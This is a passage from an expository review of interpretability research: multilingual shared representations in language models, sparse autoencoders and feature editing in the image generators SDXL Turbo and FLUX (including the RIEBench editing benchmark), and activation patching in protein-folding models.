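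The 2024 study had blamed the lean towards English on the training data without being able to test it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and varied the share of English from 90 down to 20 percent. They also trained one on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English at all. To find features, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict what the feed-forward networks add to the latent. They then scored how evenly each feature's activity spread over the languages:

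H = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the proportion of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. After rescaling, a feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and a feature that responds equally to all of them scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The scores followed the same pattern in the model without English.

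A shared space therefore doesn't depend on English. But a feature can respond equally to five languages and still lie closest to the words of one, so this result doesn't settle what makes a shared space favor one language. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mostly on English may favor it. Their models are also small by current standards, with about 178 million parameters.

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) gives its answer, "Everywhere", at the end of its full title. If that is right, the middle layers hold language-specific information alongside the shared concepts. The paper starts from the usual expectation that languages separate in the first and last layers and overlap in between.

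Körner and colleagues made a more direct comparison with English in EuroLLM. They patched in either an average of latents over languages other than English or a latent from a prompt in which the model just copies an English word. If the shared concepts were English words, the English latent should have worked better. It did at first when the model had to answer in English, but for answers in Chinese and Russian, the average was as good or better throughout. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average draws on up to 42 language pairs and the English latent on one prompt, but the result is hard to reconcile with a literal English pivot.

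The researchers mainly asked when the shared space forms, a question Wendler had listed as open in his January 2025 research plan. They ran the test on 26 copies of EuroLLM saved during training, using 398 nouns with human translations. Even in early copies, patching in the average usually gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones. They found little sign that the model started with separate concepts for each language and merged them later, which they had considered possible.

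The model doesn't access the shared space equally well in every language. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which had the smallest share of the training data of the three. Ordinary translation of Estonian, Finnish, Polish and Russian words improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated between many languages instead of mainly to and from English. They also increased the share of high-quality text at that point, so it isn't certain which change helped. For the rarest nouns in French and Spanish, patching in the average led to more errors than using no patch.

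## Features inside image generators, and the step to protein models, 2024 to 2026

To look for nameable concepts inside an image generator, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, an openly available model from Stability AI. They posted the study in October 2024 as *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. An extended version, *One-Step is Enough*, followed at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

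### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. Its training examples are pictures mixed with random noise:

noisy picture = a · picture + b · noise

The network receives the mixture and the picture's caption and learns to estimate the noise. When b is large, the picture is barely visible, so the caption is the best clue to what should be there. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and a user's prompt, then removes the noise it estimates, usually in many small steps.

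*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a paper about erasing concepts from image generators, lists three parts of a typical system: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser that works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder that converts the result into pixels. Older Stable Diffusion models typically need tens of denoising steps, often 50. SDXL Turbo needs one to four because its developers distilled it from the slower SDXL Base, training it to reach a similar result in fewer steps. With a single step, one pass through the denoiser produces the whole picture, so researchers can study that pass much as they would a language model's prediction of one token.

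The denoiser is a U-net, which first shrinks the grid of image locations and then enlarges it again. In each of its 11 transformer blocks, every location gathers information from all the other locations and from the prompt's vectors. The blocks are named for their positions, with down.2.1 in the shrinking part, mid.0 at the bottom, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 at the start of the enlarging part.

### Training on the updates of four blocks

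Surkov and colleagues chose these four blocks by removing the update of each of the 11 transformer blocks in turn and looking at how the pictures changed. They later repeated this with 20 prompts and measured the change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person and is 0 for identical pictures. Removing any one of the four blocks gave a distance between 0.35 and 0.52, while removing any of the other seven gave at most 0.28. The U-net also contains convolutional blocks without attention, and removing some of those changed the pictures more, with distances of up to 0.85.

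The researchers trained their autoencoders on the update that a block adds to the residual stream, so the features describe that block's contribution and not what earlier blocks added. They collected the updates by running SDXL Turbo in one-step mode on 1.5 million image captions. Each update covers a 16 × 16 grid of locations, with one vector per location, which gave 384 million vectors per block. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and applied it at every location.

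Each dictionary has 5,120 features, and the encoder keeps only the k largest coefficients, a method called TopK. In the best version k is 160, so at most about 3 percent of the dictionary is active at any location. Many of the published examples come from an earlier version with k = 10. That version's reconstructions captured 74 percent of the variation in the updates of down.2.1 but only 59 percent in mid.0, so the features missed a good part of what the blocks compute. A larger k captures more but leaves more active features to interpret.

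### Painting with features

To edit a picture while the model generates it, the researchers pick a feature f, a strength α and a set of locations. At those locations they change the block's update:

new update = update + α · f

With invented numbers, if the update on a cat's cheek is (1, 2) and a tiger-texture feature is (0.6, 0.8), adding the feature at strength α = 3 gives (2.8, 4.4). The remaining layers then continue as if the block itself had added tiger fur there. The real vectors have 1,280 entries. Surkov and colleagues applied a tiger-texture feature from up.0.1 to the faces of a cat and a pirate. They also used a negative α to subtract a beard feature from the pirate's chin.

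They add f to the original update instead of changing f's coefficient and decoding the result, because decoding would also introduce the reconstruction error. Their SDLens library stores and alters the model's intermediate results. Their SAEPaint app lets users draw a region with a brush and turn a feature on inside it without writing code.

They also activated single features in isolation, leaving the prompt empty and turning off every other feature at the same block. Features from down.2.1 often produced a recognisable object or scene, while features from up.0.1 produced textures. According to the project's website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the interpretability company Goodfire later used the technique to make preview images for its own features.

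### From one step to many

The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, in which the input is pure noise. Without retraining, they still captured most of the variation in the updates of four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL Base, even though the later steps in a longer process start from a half-finished picture. After a short initial period, much the same features also stayed active from one step to the next.

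Editing in SDXL Base needed one adjustment. At each step, this model runs its denoiser once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

estimate = e(no prompt) + w · [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

If a researcher adds the same feature to both runs, its effect largely cancels in the brackets. The tiger texture stayed invisible even at double strength. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other run made the texture visible.

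The transfer is useful, but it is weak evidence about diffusion models in general because SDXL Turbo descends from SDXL Base and shares its architecture. For FLUX Schnell, a generator from Black Forest Labs that uses a transformer instead of a U-net, the researchers had to train a new autoencoder. They trained it on layer 18 with a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which 20 could be active at a location. These features again transferred from one step to four, and to the related FLUX Dev with 25 steps. Small edits worked only when the researchers added the feature at all 39 layers from 18 to 56. Edits at a single layer needed very large strengths, and the researchers don't yet know why.

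### Whether the features mean one thing

If a feature can be named, the pictures that activate it should have something in common. For each feature, the researchers took ten pictures that activated it strongly and measured their similarity using CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one vector space. The average similarity was 0.76 for features in the down.2.1 block, compared with 0.65 for the block's individual neurons, 0.57 for random pictures, and 0.89 for pictures made from the same prompt. In mid.0, the difference was much smaller, with features scoring 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

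The reverse test is whether a feature becomes active whenever its concept appears. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o caption the features of down.2.1, then generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, the feature was active in some part of the image in 60 percent of these pictures, compared with 6 percent for random prompts. Some of the misses may be due to wrong captions, or to SDXL Turbo not drawing what the prompt described. For the other three blocks, GPT-4o's captions weren't good enough to run the test.

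### RIEBench: moving a pig into a bunny

Because hand-picked edits can make a method look better than it is, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. In one example, SDXL Turbo draws "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and, from the same starting noise, a pig with the same description. A segmentation tool marks the animal in each picture. The researchers then generate the bunny again, subtracting features typical of the bunny and adding features typical of the pig.

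They choose the features by a score:

score = share of activity in the pig region − share of activity in the bunny region

A feature that accounts for 6 percent of the total activity in the pig and 1 percent in the bunny scores 0.05. The researchers add the highest-scoring features and subtract the lowest-scoring ones.

A good edit raises the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the pig prompt while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture small. Both measures are needed because replacing the bunny picture with the pig picture would do very well on CLIP similarity alone. The benchmark has nine types of edit and 296 examples, all of which the researchers checked by hand.

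They compared the autoencoders with two simpler methods. One moves individual neurons instead of features. The other, activation steering, uses no dictionary. It adds the block's average update from the pig region and subtracts the one from the bunny region.

Autoencoders did not beat steering on any type of edit. The researchers report no significant differences between the three methods "in most categories", but they name exceptions in five of the nine, all involving neurons. Neurons did better at replacing one object with another when the edit could change the picture a lot, but worse than both other methods at changing content, color, material and style.

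The tie with steering is unsurprising because the sum of all the features approximates the update, so moving more of them comes closer to moving the update itself. The autoencoder adds a short list of parts that a person can inspect. It needed 40 to 640 features for these edits, while the neuron method used 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, the upper figure being every neuron in the four blocks.

None of the methods could change a pose, for example by making a dog that is lying down jump. Each location in the marked region receives the same averaged vector, which can't specify where the legs should go. When the researchers tried to delete objects, such as a laptop on a lion's table, the objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

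### Do the blocks have separate jobs?

Users of SDXL already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block. Surkov and colleagues proposed a role for all four and counted how often RIEBench selected features from each:

| Block | Proposed role | LPIPS distance when removed | Selection in RIEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | overall composition | 0.51 | seldom |
| mid.0 | abstract, low-level meaning | 0.35 | seldom |
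| up.0.0 | local details | 0.40 | most often for objects, content and pose |
| up.0.1 | color, texture and style | 0.52 | most often for color, material, background and style |

The evidence for up.0.1 is the most consistent. Besides the counts, the regions that activate its features vary less in color than those for other blocks. Its edits are also local. At one setting, they changed the active region by 125 on a scale up to 765 and the inactive region by only 27. For down.2.1, the changes were 148 and 116, as one would expect if that block arranges the whole scene.

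But the benchmark rarely selects down.2.1, which the researchers call surprising. The design of the test may explain this. The two prompts in a pair are nearly identical and start from the same noise, so the two pictures often have similar compositions and leave little for a composition block to transfer. The counts also depend on how active a feature is, not on how much it changes the picture, so a low count does not show that a block is unimportant. The block's name isn't settled either, since Surkov and colleagues label it "Change style / add object" in their conference slides.

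Other evidence is consistent with the low count for mid.0. Removing mid.0 changes the picture less than removing any of the other three, and turning its features up or down usually has subtle effects. Some of those features mark positions, such as the left edge of the main object, rather than things that are easy to add to a picture.

### Earlier and later sparse autoencoders for images

Surkov and colleagues describe their 2025 paper as the first investigation of sparse autoencoders for interpretability in text-to-image diffusion models, which is true only in a narrow sense. They cite Daujotas's *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), which had already found features for dog breeds, times of day and emotions and used them to control pictures from the diffusion model Kandinsky. But Daujotas took these features from the CLIP image vectors that Kandinsky receives as input, not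 from the computation inside the generator. Ijishakin and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to a U-net in 2024.

Others soon used the method, mainly to stop generators from producing unwanted content. Cywiński and Deja used it in *SAeUron* (2025) to make diffusion models unlearn concepts. *Concept Steerers* (2025) works before the generator starts, using an autoencoder trained on the vectors of text prompts, including prompts for unsafe content. *Revelio* (2025), whose aim is closer to that of the SDXL study, uses sparse autoencoders to identify visual properties that diffusion models represent internally.

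Researchers disagree somewhat about how far training on one step can go. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, presented at the same conference as the SDXL study, focus on the multi-step process itself. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, also give their networks the number of the current denoising step. Without the step number, the networks for FLUX Schnell's text vectors made twice the error or needed several times as many active features. This result is compatible with that of Surkov and colleagues, who had trained only on FLUX's image vectors. Still, one step may not be enough for every part of a model.

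Mazur and colleagues used transcoders, as Harrasse and colleagues had done for multilingual models, and compared them with sparse autoencoders of the same design. The transcoders matched or slightly outperformed the autoencoders at combining accuracy with few active features. They also let a researcher trace which earlier features produced a later one, which isn't possible with a separate autoencoder at each block. When FLUX gave an object its usual color despite the prompt, changing a group of features found by tracing corrected the color more often than changing the obvious feature alone. Tracing one graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end chip, and the graph covers only a single feature at a single denoising step.

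Whether to use sparse autoencoders or simpler methods depends on the purpose. Another group tested them on FLUX and found their features more interpretable than the model's neurons. But a method that needs less computation, using stored examples as its dictionary instead of learning one, did about as well. In a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, sparse autoencoders did worse than both prompting and simple differences between average latents. Given that result and the tie on RIEBench, control is a weak reason to train one. The better reason is to find out what a block represents when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

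### Patching protein models

Wendler had included protein models in his January 2025 plan, and in February 2026 he and Kevin Lu were lead authors of a study of three of them, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. These models keep one latent for each amino acid and another for each pair of amino acids. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) copied latents from a protein containing a hairpin (a strand that doubles back on itself) into one with a helix in the same place, and vice versa. Copying both kinds of latent at all 48 blocks transferred the shape in about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts.

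The researchers patched one block at a time and found two stages. In early blocks, copying the amino acids' own latents works best, because the model is still passing chemical information such as electric charge from them to the pair latents. In later blocks, only the pair latents matter much, and they increasingly encode distances. When the researchers pushed the early latents of two neighboring helices towards opposite charges, hairpins formed in all three models. The two stages are less clearly divided in Boltz-1, where patching the pair latents works across most of the network.

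The charge experiment shows that the models use chemistry biologists already know, a more modest result than the new science Wendler had hoped to extract. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later applied sparse autoencoders to ESMFold and found a similar split between its parts. Features from the folding network greatly improved predictions of which amino acids touch, while the language model that feeds it already supplied most properties of single amino acids.
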